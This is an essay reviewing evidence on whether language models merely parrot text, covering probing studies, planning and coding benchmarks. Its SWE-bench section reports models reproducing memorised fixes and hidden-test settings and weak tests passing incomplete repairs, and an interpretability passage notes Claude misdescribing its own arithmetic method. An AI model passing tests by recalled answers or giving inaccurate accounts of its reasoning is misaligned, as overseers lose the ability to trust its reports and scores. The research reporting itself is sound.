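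GPT-4 had gone through post-training, so base models are a better test of Bender and Koller's claims. *From Brewing to Resolution* (2026) compares models of about 7 billion parameters on 200 CRUXEval problems, which the models had to answer directly. Llama 2 got 17.5% right, Code Llama 36.5% and DeepSeek-Coder 45.5%. Meta made Code Llama by training Llama 2 further, mostly on code, so the extra training on code seems to have roughly doubled the score. *Think Twice* (2026) reports CRUXEval scores of 40% and 42% for two newer small base models, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3.5 9B. All these models get more than half the problems wrong, but their scores are much too high to be the result of guessing.

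The output of longer programs is harder for language models to predict. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) uses 371 programs, most from programming contests, with shorter and longer inputs. One program reads a string of zeros and ones and updates three running totals at each character. The correct output is 9 for a string of five characters and 251,502 for a string of 1,002.

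The best model in the test was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which by then was no longer the company's strongest. Reasoning at length and without tools, it gave the correct output for 93% of the shorter inputs and 77% of the longer ones. It scored 65.5% when asked for the values of the variables at a point inside a loop. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered only 6 of 120 questions about one routine from a library for analysing networks, and the other models answered none correctly.

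| Test | Model | Answering at once | Writing out steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short Python programs, 2021 | 137-billion-parameter model | 16% | not reported |
| CRUXEval, 200 problems, 2026 | DeepSeek-Coder, about 7 billion parameters | 45.5% | not reported |
| CRUXEval, 2024 | GPT-4 | 63% | about 81% |
| Contest and other programs, shorter inputs, 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 46% (minimal reasoning) | 93% |
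| The same programs, longer inputs, 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 33% (minimal reasoning) | 77% |

The tests differ in difficulty, so the rows do not form a single trend. The gap between the last two columns is more informative. Most of what recent models can do here depends on being allowed to write out the steps, as people do when they trace a loop on paper. A right answer does not prove that a model went through the loop 1,002 times, since it may have found a formula that gives the total directly, as a good programmer would try to do.

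Bender and Koller's thought experiment, taken strictly, is still untested. The model they imagined was trained only on code, with no sample inputs or outputs. None of the models above meets that condition, because the web is full of unit tests, tutorials that print a program's output underneath it, and forum posts that quote error messages.

But they also wrote that a learner could use unit tests only if its developer had equipped it to recognize and interpret them. That part of the concession was too strict. Base models are not equipped this way and are trained to predict unit tests like any other text, yet they have learned a fair amount about what programs do.

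Meta's work supports another of Bender and Koller's points, that what the training data leave out matters. Meta trained the model described in *CWM* (2025) partly on records of Python programs running, to teach it more about code than the text of programs can. Training on such records raised a smaller, 8-billion-parameter model's CRUXEval output score from 45% to 74%, according to *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*. Examples of inputs and outputs alone seem to help less. When Gu and colleagues trained Code Llama on nearly 140,000 problems much like those in the benchmark, its accuracy levelled off below 70%.

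### Fifteen prompts and a bet

In January 2020, Marcus published an article listing simple prompts that GPT-2 had completed badly. His article with Davis on GPT-3 followed that August. In *My Bet*, in June 2022, Scott Alexander gave a newer version of GPT-3 nine prompts from the first article and six from the second.

Asked for the total after two trophies are put on a table and another is added, GPT-2 answered five and the new model answered three. For getting a dining table through a doorway, the 2020 model's solution was to saw the door in half, and the new model's was to take the legs off the table. In the story about the stained suit, the new model still justified wearing a bathing suit to court. Alexander counted between five and seven successes out of nine on the first group, depending on how strict the grading is, and four and a half out of six on the second.

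Alexander thought some of the remaining failures were reasonable. The model completed "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent" with "Spanish". Marcus had wanted "English", but Americans seldom tell each other they are fluent in English. When Alexander asked what the first language of someone from Trenton would most likely be, the model answered "English".

According to Alexander, critics repeatedly publish failures as proof that a model lacks real intelligence, and within a year or two those failures disappear in a bigger model of the same kind. But his evidence did not show that size was the cause, because OpenAI had trained the newer GPT-3 further to follow instructions and had not said that it was bigger than the old one.

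Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, responded by running 80 of their 2020 prompts on the same newer version. They counted 40 successes, 32 failures and 8 flawed answers. The success rate was 50%, against 45% in 2020, a difference that could easily be chance with samples this small. They agreed that bizarre answers had become rarer and that the model's answers stayed on topic better. One answer, for instance, took into account that four children on a camping trip still had a leaky tent to deal with after a bear had run off. But the model failed all four questions about eclipses seen from the moon. It also did worse than before on some problems, such as counting the frogs on a log after two of six leave and three join, where its answer changed from the correct seven in 2020 to five in 2022.

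Davis and Marcus also pointed out that Alexander had rerun only prompts that the old model failed, so he could detect improvement but not decline. Chance alone could also look like improvement. If an unchanged model answers each prompt correctly half the time, it will get about half of its failures right when they are rerun. In their own run of the six prompts that Alexander took from the 2020 article, Davis and Marcus got three successes, one flawed answer and two failures.

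Their grading was strict in some places and generous in others. When a diner had no spoon for cold soup, the model suggested asking the waiter for one, or for a fork or a straw if there were no spoons, and they failed this answer because it mentioned a fork. But they passed an answer in which a teaspoon of lubricant made cranberry juice "extremely sweet and syrupy". Grading answers like these differently could shift the total by several points either way.

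Marcus, in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, accepted that the chance of a correct answer to any given example had gone up, at least from GPT-2 to GPT-3, but denied that this addressed the underlying problem, the lack of "cognitive models of the world". He offered to bet that he and Davis would find lots of failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day if OpenAI gave them unrestricted access to GPT-4 and it was basically the same design with more data.

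Alexander turned the bet down because he expected them to win it. The number of failures a tester can find in a day is a poor measure of how often a model fails, and a determined tester could probably find many in a person too. He preferred to predict how models would compare with people. He gave a 66% chance that before 2030 a language model would make few or no embarrassing mistakes on such questions, and suggested a ten-year-old as the standard.

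He had also asked a five-year-old the fifteen questions, and she got 73% right, compared with 63% for GPT-3. One child is a weak baseline, and she may have failed for different reasons, such as never having heard of Mykonos. But her score weakens the argument that a few silly answers prove the absence of a world model, since few people would say that a five-year-old lacks one.

Within weeks of GPT-4's release in March 2023, a reader of Alexander's post gave it all fifteen prompts, asked for short answers, and judged every answer correct. Other people soon found new failures, such as naming the wrong word when asked for the third word of a sentence. In *GPT-4 Can't Reason*, Arkoudas (2023) tested the model on 21 other reasoning problems. He acknowledged a very substantial improvement over the previous model but remained highly sceptical that GPT-4 could reason.

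The results confirm both Alexander's prediction that the published examples would soon stop working and Marcus's prediction that new ones would be easy to find. Neither set of prompts measures how often GPT-4 failed on ordinary questions, because the fifteen older prompts came from lists of what earlier models got wrong, and a critic looking for weaknesses wrote the 21 new ones.

### Had the models seen the questions before?

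The main objection to the GPT-4 result is contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. Marcus raised it in 2022, pointing out that OpenAI kept its training data secret and might have added his examples. By 2023 the examples were well known. The training data could have included them by accident, in text collected from the web, or because someone at OpenAI had written good answers to them for post-training.

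Accidental training on the examples is a less likely explanation than it sounds. Marcus's articles printed the prompts together with the wrong answers, so a model that simply repeated that text would still say that the person who drank the grape juice died. Alexander's post printed some correct answers, but it appeared in June 2022, and OpenAI said that the vast majority of GPT-4's pre-training data ended in September 2021. Deliberate training on the examples is harder for outsiders to rule out.

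The usual check for contamination is to change the questions. Alexander tried a similar example alongside each of the prompts from the GPT-2 article and concluded that OpenAI had not added Marcus's examples by hand. In 2023, someone reworded a couple of the prompts for GPT-4 and found that it did just as well. Both checks are evidence against contamination, but they are small, and Alexander did not publish his variants.

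Arithmetic is much better protected, because a tester can draw new sums at random from a range too large to memorize. Code is somewhere in between. The contest programs in the 2026 test are public, and a model may have learned the algorithms in training, but the researchers made new inputs, so memorized outputs would not help. They did not measure how much of the material was in the models' training data.

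Testers can change the inputs in stories too. They can make the table narrower than the doorway, for example, which changes the right answer but barely changes the wording. A model that has memorized the original will then give the old answer. Fifteen fixed prompts cannot provide this evidence. A correct reply from a 2026 model shows almost nothing, because the prompts and good answers to them have been on the web for years.

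### The object on the table

LeCun predicted in January 2022 that a model trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because no text explains it.

In one relevant test that June, Davis and Marcus asked the newer GPT-3, which was trained only on text, how to get a wide dining table into the living room. Its answer included removing any items on or near the table before turning it and carrying it through. A model could copy that step from a removal firm's checklist without being able to predict what would happen to a vase left on top. Even so, such checklists are part of the indirect evidence that text gives a model for the rule.

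Today's chatbots answer LeCun's question correctly. By itself this is weak evidence, since the interview put the supposedly missing sentence into text, and many current models also learn from images. Variations on the question would be a better test, because a model that had memorized only LeCun's sentence would get some of them wrong. When a table moves, a book on it moves too, a lamp hanging from the ceiling above does not, and a marble may roll off. If someone pulls away a tablecloth quickly enough, the plates stay roughly where they were.

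The 2022 version of GPT-3 was unreliable on questions about physical objects. Its answers included a workable way to reach a bag of flour under a sack of potatoes, but also a suggestion that flour covered in dishwashing detergent might be worth washing. LeCun was right that such models had learned much less about objects from text than a child knows. His stronger claim, that no amount of text could teach them the rule about the table, depended on the idea that a model can learn only what somebody has spelled out. GPT-3's arithmetic results were already evidence against that idea in 2020.

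## What has been found inside the models

A correct answer to a sum or a coding question does not reveal how the model produced it. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" says a model works by "haphazardly stitching together" sequences of words. Researchers can check part of that claim by examining a network while it runs.

Researchers mainly use two methods to study the inside of a model, probes and interventions. As a model processes a text, each layer produces lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small program that researchers train to predict some fact from the activations, such as whether a sentence is about the past. If the probe also succeeds on new texts, the activations contain information about that fact. In an intervention, researchers change the activations partway through the computation and see how the output changes. If replacing the pattern for "past" with the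 pattern for "present" changes the next verb the model writes, the model was using that information.

### Reading a board from a list of moves

The best-known experiment of this kind uses the board game Othello. Two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. One move can flip discs in several directions, so working out the state of the board from a list of moves takes some work.

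Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small GPT-type network to predict the next move in 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can move, and nothing indicated which squares were neighbours. The network received no rules and never saw a board. After training, its first choice was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To test for memorisation, the researchers trained another network without any games that began with one particular opening move, which excluded a quarter of all possible games. That network still chose illegal moves 0.02% of the time.

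They then trained probes to say whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probe was wrong on about 1.7% of squares, while probes of the same type applied to an untrained network were wrong on about 25% or more. Simpler probes, which could only compute weighted sums of the activations, were wrong more than 20% of the time. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) that the simpler probes work well if each disc is labeled "mine" or "yours", relative to the player whose turn it is, instead of black or white.

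Li and colleagues altered the activations until the probe reported a different colour for one disc. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting as errors both illegal moves it included and legal moves it left out. The new predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 for the original ones. The researchers also tested positions that no legal game can reach, where the network could not have looked up the right moves. There the averages were 0.06 and 2.59.

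The Othello result refutes the argument that a network trained only to predict sequences can learn nothing but which items tend to follow which. It is not evidence that GPT-4 can represent the layout of a table in a doorway, because Othello is far simpler than the world people write about.

### Separating the model from the probe

Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, did a similar experiment with short programs that steer a robot around a grid. Each of their 500,000 training examples consisted of five starting grids, the five resulting grids, and a program of six to ten instructions that turned the first set into the second. The examples left out the states in between. After training, the model wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new tasks, although nobody had equipped it to interpret inputs and outputs, which Bender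 and Koller had thought necessary.

As the model wrote each instruction, probes predicted from its activations where the robot would be, which way it would face and whether there was an obstacle in front of it. The strongest probe scored 82%. That score alone doesn't establish that the activations represented the robot's situation, because they might have held only a list of the instructions so far, and the probe might have learned to run those instructions from the correct answers it was trained on.

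Jin and Rinard therefore redefined the instructions so that, for example, "turn right" meant "move forward". They calculated where the robot would have gone under the new definitions and trained new probes to read those positions from the same activations. The new probes did worse than the old ones, although they should have done as well if the activations held only a list of instructions. Accuracy fell from 82% to 76% for the strongest probe and from 79% to 67% for a mid-sized one. When the researchers only swapped left and right, accuracy fell by about two points for both.

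The drop is good evidence that the model kept track of the robot to some extent. But the strongest probe still scored 76% for definitions the model had never been trained on, so a high score is much weaker evidence about a model than it seems. A control like this one is needed to tell whether the model or the probe computed the information, and an intervention is needed to tell whether the model used it.

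### A map of Manhattan

Even information that a model does use may not form a coherent picture. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained three networks on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Each set of directions listed the start, the destination and the turns, such as "north" or "southwest". One network learned from shortest routes, one from slightly varied shortest routes and one from random walks. All three almost always predicted a legal next turn, and the one trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new trips.

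Vafa and colleagues explain with a version of Connect Four why legal moves can be weak evidence. Suppose the grid has seven columns and is 1,000 rows high. A program that picks a column at random, with no information about the board, will make a legal move more than 99% of the time, because columns are rarely full. (This objection has less force for Othello, where the untrained network nearly always chose an illegal move.)

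They therefore used stricter tests. One test used pairs of routes that led to the same intersection and had the same destination, so any continuation of one also worked for the other. The networks often failed to treat such routes alike. In another test, the researchers replaced some turns with random legal ones, as if the driver had met a detour. They also drew the map that each network's directions implied, and got streets that ran in impossible directions or needed flyovers above other streets.

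Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas looked inside these networks in *World Modeling in Transformers* (September 2026) and came to a different conclusion about the one trained on random walks. They could read the taxi's current position from the network's activations with at least 90% accuracy for nearly every intersection. They also changed the position in the activations to another intersection next to the destination. In 93% of 200 trials, the network then chose the turn that would have been right from that intersection, which it never did without the change.

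| Training routes | Legal next turns | Treating equivalent routes alike (1 is perfect) | Valid rides with 10% random detours | Intersections that a probe reads with at least 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | almost 100% | 0.10 | 8% | 13% |
| Varied shortest | almost 100% | 0.05 | 3% | 17% |
| Random walks | almost 100% | 0.50 | 100% | 99.6% |

The first three columns of results come from Vafa and colleagues, and the last from Beckmann and colleagues.

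Beckmann and colleagues investigated why a network with such a good map gave directions that implied a bad one. They found that it stored more than 4,500 intersections in overlapping patterns. The signal for the current position weakened late in long rides that were still far from their destination, a situation that was rare in training. The pattern for a different intersection could then take over, and the network chose a turn that was legal there but not where the taxi was. Most of these mix-ups did no harm, and the network usually recovered its position from earlier steps, whereas LeCun's formula assumes that errors are permanent. When the researchers strengthened the correct signal, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. The score for treating equivalent routes alike rose only from 0.52 to 0.69, so the weak signal explains part of the problem but perhaps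 not all of it.

The original criticism holds for the two networks trained on shortest routes. Both had poor maps by either team's measures, yet one still found the best route nearly every time, so success at a task does not prove that a network has a world model. Vafa and colleagues saw the same contrast in Othello, where a network trained on championship games failed as soon as they forced unexpected moves on it, while one trained on random games performed almost perfectly. Random moves reach many situations that skilled players and sensible drivers avoid, which probably makes learned shortcuts less useful.

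They also tested large language models on puzzles about who sits where. GPT-4 solved every three-person puzzle whose clues allowed only one seating arrangement. But when two sets of clues allowed the same arrangements, it often gave different answers about which further statements could be true, scoring 0.21 where a consistent solver would score 1.

### Orbits without gravity

In a later study, Vafa and two of the same colleagues turned to physics. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network on simulated orbits until it could predict the positions of planets accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen. The simulations followed Newton's law of gravitation, in which the force between two bodies depends on their masses and the distance r between them:

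F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

A probe can often extract several different descriptions from the same activations, without showing which one the network uses. The researchers therefore trained the network further on a small set of examples in which the answer was the force on a planet. If the network had already been using forces to predict orbits, a few examples should have been enough for it to give the forces correctly. Instead, the forces it predicted were badly wrong, and the formula that best fitted them was nonsensical and changed depending on which solar systems were sampled.

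Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute much of the failure to the design of that network. It received each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens, and at the start of training the tokens for neighbouring positions were no more alike than those for distant ones. Even after training on 20 billion tokens, the network represented only roughly which positions were close together, so it could hardly have learned a force that depends on distance.

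Liu and colleagues gave their own networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training, so that small errors would not build up. They then varied how much of the past each network could use. With a long history, a network fitted an ellipse to the orbit and continued it, much as the astronomer Johannes Kepler described orbits before Newton. With only the last few positions, it developed an internal representation of the gravitational force. Two positions are enough in principle, because over a short time step

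next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

and gravity determines the acceleration from the current position.

Training on prediction can therefore lead a network to learn Newton's forces. But Liu and colleagues knew the answer in advance and chose designs that favoured it, and their successful networks predicted numbers instead of tokens, so their result does not show that a language model would find such a law unaided. Both studies also weaken Sutskever's argument that good prediction requires understanding the reality behind the text. A network can predict an orbit very well by fitting an ellipse, without representing gravity, though it is still doing more than repeating sequences of positions.

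### A planned rhyme and a sum

The networks described so far were small, and each had a single task. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. They built a second network that imitates the model with 30 million "features", many of which respond to something recognisable, such as Texas or words that rhyme with "it". They traced which features influenced which others, then tested their explanation by changing the corresponding activity in the original model.

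Claude correctly answered "Austin" when asked to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. A trace of the model's computation showed a step from Dallas to Texas and another from Texas to Austin, alongside a direct path from Dallas to Austin. When researchers replaced the model's internal activity for Texas with its activity for California, it answered "Sacramento".

Anthropic researchers gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming couplet. It wrote a second line ending in "a starving rabbit". The researchers said they had expected the model to write word by word with little forethought. Instead, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before it began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature there, the model wrote towards "habit" instead. In a random sample of 25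 poems, inserting the feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break made the next line end in that word 70% of the time, and the model usually wrote a new sentence leading up to it.

Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* contrasted this finding with the view that models are merely sophisticated autocomplete machines, though Claude still wrote the line one token at a time.

Claude used two parallel processes to add 36 and 59. One estimated that the answer was somewhere around 92. The other used a stored fact, that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5, and together they produced 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, adding the ones and carrying the 1. A model's account of its own method is therefore poor evidence about what happens inside it.

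The feature for 6 + 9 was also active in texts that don't look like sums. One was a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding the volume number to 1959, the year before the journal was founded, gives the year of publication, 1995. Replacing the feature with the one for 9 + 9 made the model predict 1998. The model calculated partly from a memorized table of small sums, as most people do, but it applied that table even where nobody had written out a sum.

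Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they found signs of planned words in only about half of the poems. They published the cases where the method worked. Claude 3.5 Haiku had also gone through post-training, so the traces cannot show how much of this a base model would do.

### Invented rules and misapplied definitions

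A behavioural test can put the meaning of an instruction in conflict with familiar word patterns. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026; preliminary version published in September), Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues described invented languages to models in plain English, without giving any examples of the languages. They tested GPT-4o, OLMo 2, Qwen3 with and without written reasoning, and Llama 3, the only base model. Each set-up produced 50 answers per rule.

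One set of prompts listed letter pairs that are rare in English. Some of the prompts asked for an ordinary English story, and others asked for a story in a new language built from the same pairs. In GPT-4o's answers, the pairs made up about 0.2% of all letter pairs in the typical English story and 57% in the typical story in the new language. Copying unusual material from the prompt would not produce such a difference.

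In another task, the models had to add an irrelevant second verb to every verb and mark it with "-qw". When the instructions stressed that the two verbs should be unrelated, the verbs in each pair became less similar in meaning in all five set-ups. The hardest task was a translation that involved about 17 rules, and its correct answer shared no characters with the prompt. Qwen3 with written reasoning sometimes got it exactly right. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, its typical answer scored 0.65, compared with 0.06 for GPT-4o and 0 for OLMo 2 and Llama 3.

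The original parrot claim was about base models, so the results for Llama 3 matter most to it, and they are weak and mixed. Llama 3 used the rare letter pairs slightly more when asked to write in the new language than when the prompt merely mentioned them, but the difference could easily be chance. It did choose less related verbs when told to. On an easier translation, its answers were closer to the correct one than random strings were, but copying bits of the prompt might achieve that too. Zimmerman and colleagues conclude that surface patterns are not an adequate explanation even for base models. Their evidence is convincing for the better post-trained models but only suggestive for Llama 3.

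*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), a study of 7 models and 32 concepts, presents the opposite kind of result. The models defined concepts correctly 94.2% of the time, but after defining a concept correctly they often failed to recognise, produce or edit examples of it. For example, GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, and then filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme.

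A student who can define a concept well can usually handle simple examples of it. The Potemkin results show that this does not carry over to language models, perhaps because training text contains so many definitions. These results fit the parrot description better than anything in the Othello experiment does. But they do not rule out that the models also had a useful representation of the concept and failed to apply it. Beckmann and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Michael Lepori and others, which found that language models can form representations from material in a prompt but sometimes fail to use them.

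### Text copied word for word

Language models sometimes repeat their training data exactly. In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues had GPT-2 generate a large amount of text, picked out 1,800 passages they suspected were copied, and confirmed that about 600 of them were in its training data word for word. Some contained people's names and contact details.

Larger models can store whole chapters. In 2025, A. Feder Cooper and colleagues measured how much of the first Harry Potter book Llama 3.1 70B had memorised. For 42% of the book, the model had at least a 50% chance of reproducing the next 50 tokens exactly when given the text before them. This requires an average probability of about 98.6% or higher for each correct token, because 0.986⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5.

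Copying on this scale matters for privacy and copyright. The training task encourages it, since memorising a much-repeated passage lowers the loss. But a network can memorise some texts and still learn general procedures for others. Exact copying cannot explain how a model predicts legal moves from Othello positions that never occur in a game, or why it writes a different line of a poem when someone alters the rhyme it had planned.

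### Which versions of the claim fail

The strictest version of the parrot claim is that training on prediction can produce only a record of which words or symbols tend to occur together, never a model of the situation behind the text. The experiments with the Othello network and the random-walk taxi network refute this claim. Post-training cannot explain either result, because both networks learned from prediction alone.

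It is harder to say how far this applies to large models trained on ordinary text. The traces of Claude rule out the claim that such a model never plans ahead or combines facts in steps, but they cover only selected prompts in one post-trained model. Probes provide evidence about base models. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, for instance, used them to read a rough map of the world from Llama 2's activations as it processed place names. Nobody has measured how much of a language model's everyday output depends on representations like these and how much on shallower patterns.

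A more modest version of these descriptions is that models often rely on shortcuts, repeat text and fail to apply what they have learned. The networks trained on shortest taxi routes, the Potemkin results and the memorised books all support it. Research on the inside of models also hasn't refuted Bender and Koller's thesis about meaning, because a pattern inside a network is not by itself a relation to something outside language.

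## Programming and long computer tasks

Code editors have long autocompleted single names. In June 2021, GitHub's Copilot, which ran on an OpenAI language model, extended this to whole lines and functions. If a language model is only a stronger version of that feature, it should be able to complete fragments of code and recombine examples from its training text, but not build a working system or carry out a plan whose later steps depend on the earlier ones.

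### Forecasts from 2022

Critics seldom made specific predictions about programming. Marcus came closest in May 2022, in a public letter to Elon Musk that listed five things AI would still be unable to do in 2029. One was to reliably write bug-free programs of more than 10,000 lines from a description in ordinary language, without just combining existing libraries. That date has not arrived. The standard is also high, since human programmers don't reliably write 10,000 lines without a bug either.

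The blogger nostalgebraist made a broader forecast in *gpt-4 prediction*. The post is undated, but it discusses ChatGPT and places GPT-4's release in the following year, so it probably dates from December 2022. Nostalgebraist predicted that GPT-4 "won't be very useful" and that, for at least a year after its release, companies would use it for roughly the same work as GPT-3, mostly marketing text and some help with coding. The post gives a product that did "all the tasks we expect of a typical junior SDE" (software development engineer) as one example of what would prove the forecast wrong.

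On that example, nostalgebraist was right, because GPT-4 did not do a junior developer's job in its first year. But the post also said that either its forecast or OpenAI's revenue projection would come true, and not both. Reuters reported in December 2022 that OpenAI expected $1 billion in revenue in 2024, and press accounts put the actual figure at about $3.7 billion. The forecast did not rest on the autocomplete view, since nostalgebraist thought the models were obviously good for many things but that nobody yet knew how to use them or what other systems to combine them with.

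The easiest claim to test came from Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, and his group, who first published their benchmark *PlanBench* (2022) under the title "Large Language Models Still Can't Plan".

### Four blocks on a table

The group's main test is a block-stacking puzzle called Blocksworld. The model may pick up a block from the table, put it down, stack it on another block or unstack it. It can hold only one block at a time and can't move a block that has another on top.

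*Exploring and Benchmarking the Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2024) includes a typical small problem, here with letters for the blocks. C is on B, B is on A, and A and D are on the table. The goal is to have D on A and C on B. The shortest plans have eight steps, and this is one of them:

1. Unstack C from B.
2. Put C down.
3. Unstack B from A.
4. Put B down.
5. Pick up D.
6. Stack D on A.
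7. Pick up C.
8. Stack C on B.

C starts on B, as the goal requires, but every solution has to take C off and put it back because B is in the way. A program that only wrote steps resembling the goal would get stuck. Scoring is exact because a checking program can simulate the plan and reject any forbidden step.

*On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (February 2023) tested GPT-3, a version of it trained to follow instructions, and an open model called BLOOM. The models' plans worked about 3% of the time on average. GPT-3 and BLOOM solved none of the five-block problems, although most of the problems needed no more than eight steps. In a preliminary test, 70% of people found a shortest plan.

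The disguised version, Mystery Blocksworld, has the same rules but different words. "Pick up" becomes "attack", "unstack" becomes "feast", and one object "craves" another instead of standing on it. A conventional planning program solves both versions equally easily. If a model does much worse on the disguised one, it was relying on familiar words about blocks.

Kambhampati's group published these scores for 600 problems of each kind, with no worked example in the prompt:

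| Model | Year of release | Ordinary blocks | Disguised blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | about 35% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | about 63% | 0.8% |
| o1-preview, a reasoning model | 2024 | 98% | 53% |

GPT-4's sharp drop in performance on the disguised problems is some of the best evidence for the critics' view of 2023 models. It suggests that GPT-4 had learned a lot about texts on stacking blocks but little about planning. People would probably also do worse on the disguised version, but not 200 times worse. Llama's result shows that a model can improve greatly on the familiar puzzle while learning almost nothing that carries over to the disguised one.

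By contrast, o1-preview solved more than half of the disguised problems, though its score still fell by many points when only the wording changed. It solved only about 24% of larger puzzles, which had up to 20 blocks and needed at least 20 steps. In November 2025, Augusto Corrêa and two colleagues found that GPT-5 solved about as many standard planning problems as LAMA, a well-known planning program. They also found that disguising the problems hurt the new models less than it had hurt earlier ones.

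Even so, *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) states that standard models consistently fail beyond a few blocks, and cites work from 2023 and 2024. Bowman warned about findings like this, which are true of old models but are still repeated as general facts.

### From short functions to real projects

Each problem in OpenAI's HumanEval benchmark, released in July 2021, requires a model to write one short function from an English description. A program then tests the code by running it on several inputs. OpenAI's researchers wrote the 164 problems by hand to keep the answers out of the training data. GPT-3 solved none of them. Codex, a GPT model that OpenAI had trained further on code from GitHub, solved 28.8% on the first attempt. That further training was still next-token prediction, so prediction alone was enough to write some short functions.

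Another result in the same paper fits the autocomplete view much better. The researchers combined simple operations, such as making a text lowercase or removing every third letter, into longer instructions. Codex could do the individual operations, but each one added to an instruction cut its success rate by a factor of two to three, the kind of steady decline that LeCun's formula assumes.

SWE-bench, released in October 2023, uses real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the project's code as it was before the repair. It must change the code so that tests which used to fail now pass, without breaking anything that worked. It does not see the tests. Claude 2, the best model at first, solved about 2% of the problems. In August 2024 OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a cleaned-up selection of 500 problems, and the best score reached 80.9% by early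 2026.

OpenAI then stopped using the test. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published on 23 February, describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model could not solve consistently. At least 59% of them, or about 82 problems, had serious faults. In one, the tests required a function named "get_annotation", which the bug report never mentioned, so a correct fix that used any other name failed. The faulty problems made up about 16% of the whole set, so 80.9% was close to the highest score to expect from a model that solved the problems honestly.

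Contamination raised scores. When OpenAI gave Gemini 3 Flash only a problem's identification number, the model reproduced the bug report's details and the exact repair. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one of them, the model recalled from the project's later release notes a setting that the hidden tests required.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where the best scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but it later withdrew that recommendation too. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public problems are broken. Human reviewers counted 249 broken problems, which leaves 482 sound ones. A score of 80.3% means 587 passes, so at least 105 must have been on problems the reviewers considered broken. Some broken problems have tests so weak that an incomplete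 repair passes.

Passing tests is also a lower standard than writing code that a project would accept. Project maintainers rejected about half of the SWE-bench solutions that had passed the tests, often for poor quality or ignoring the project's conventions, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a benchmark built around the higher standard. More than 20 maintainers of open-source projects helped write its 150 tasks, which took about 40 hours each to write, and listed the defects that would make them refuse a change. A solution passes only if it has none of these defects.

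Cognition, which makes coding agents, launched version 2.0 on 27 October 2026. In Anthropic's comparison of models the next month, its own Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score, 49.1%.

| Test | What it asks for | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (2021) | One short function | 28.8% (Codex, 2021) | 67% (GPT-4, 2023) |
| SWE-bench Verified (2024) | A repair for a real bug report | 33% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 80.9% (early 2026) |
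| SWE-bench Pro | A longer change to a real project | 23.3% | 80.3% eight months later |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (2026) | A change a maintainer would merge | 49.1% (Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026) | none yet |

The rise from 2% is far too large to be explained by faulty tests and leaked answers. Agents now repair real software that somebody else wrote, which the autocomplete view gave no reason to expect.

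### Tests, tools and loops

Much of the improvement came from letting models run code. In May 2024, John Yang and colleagues at Princeton University published SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model open files, edit them, run commands and read the results. GPT-4 Turbo had solved 1.3% of SWE-bench when it had to write each fix in a single response, working from the bug report and some relevant files. The same model solved 12.5% with SWE-agent, so extra training cannot explain the difference.

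An error message gives the model new information. If a repair fails with an error showing that line 40 received text instead of a number, the model can trace where the text came from. It therefore doesn't have to predict everything the program will do, and it can correct its mistakes, a possibility that LeCun's formula excludes.

Developers also began to train models by running their code against tests. In the method that DeepSeek used for R1, the model makes several attempts at a problem. Each attempt scores 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails, and the training program compares each score with the group's average. If two of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25. The two passing attempts are 0.75 above it, so training makes their tokens more likely, and the six failing attempts are 0.25 below it, so their tokens become less likely. If all eight fail, every score equals the average and the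 model learns nothing from them. The method therefore needs a model that can already pass sometimes, and that initial ability comes mostly from learning to predict text.

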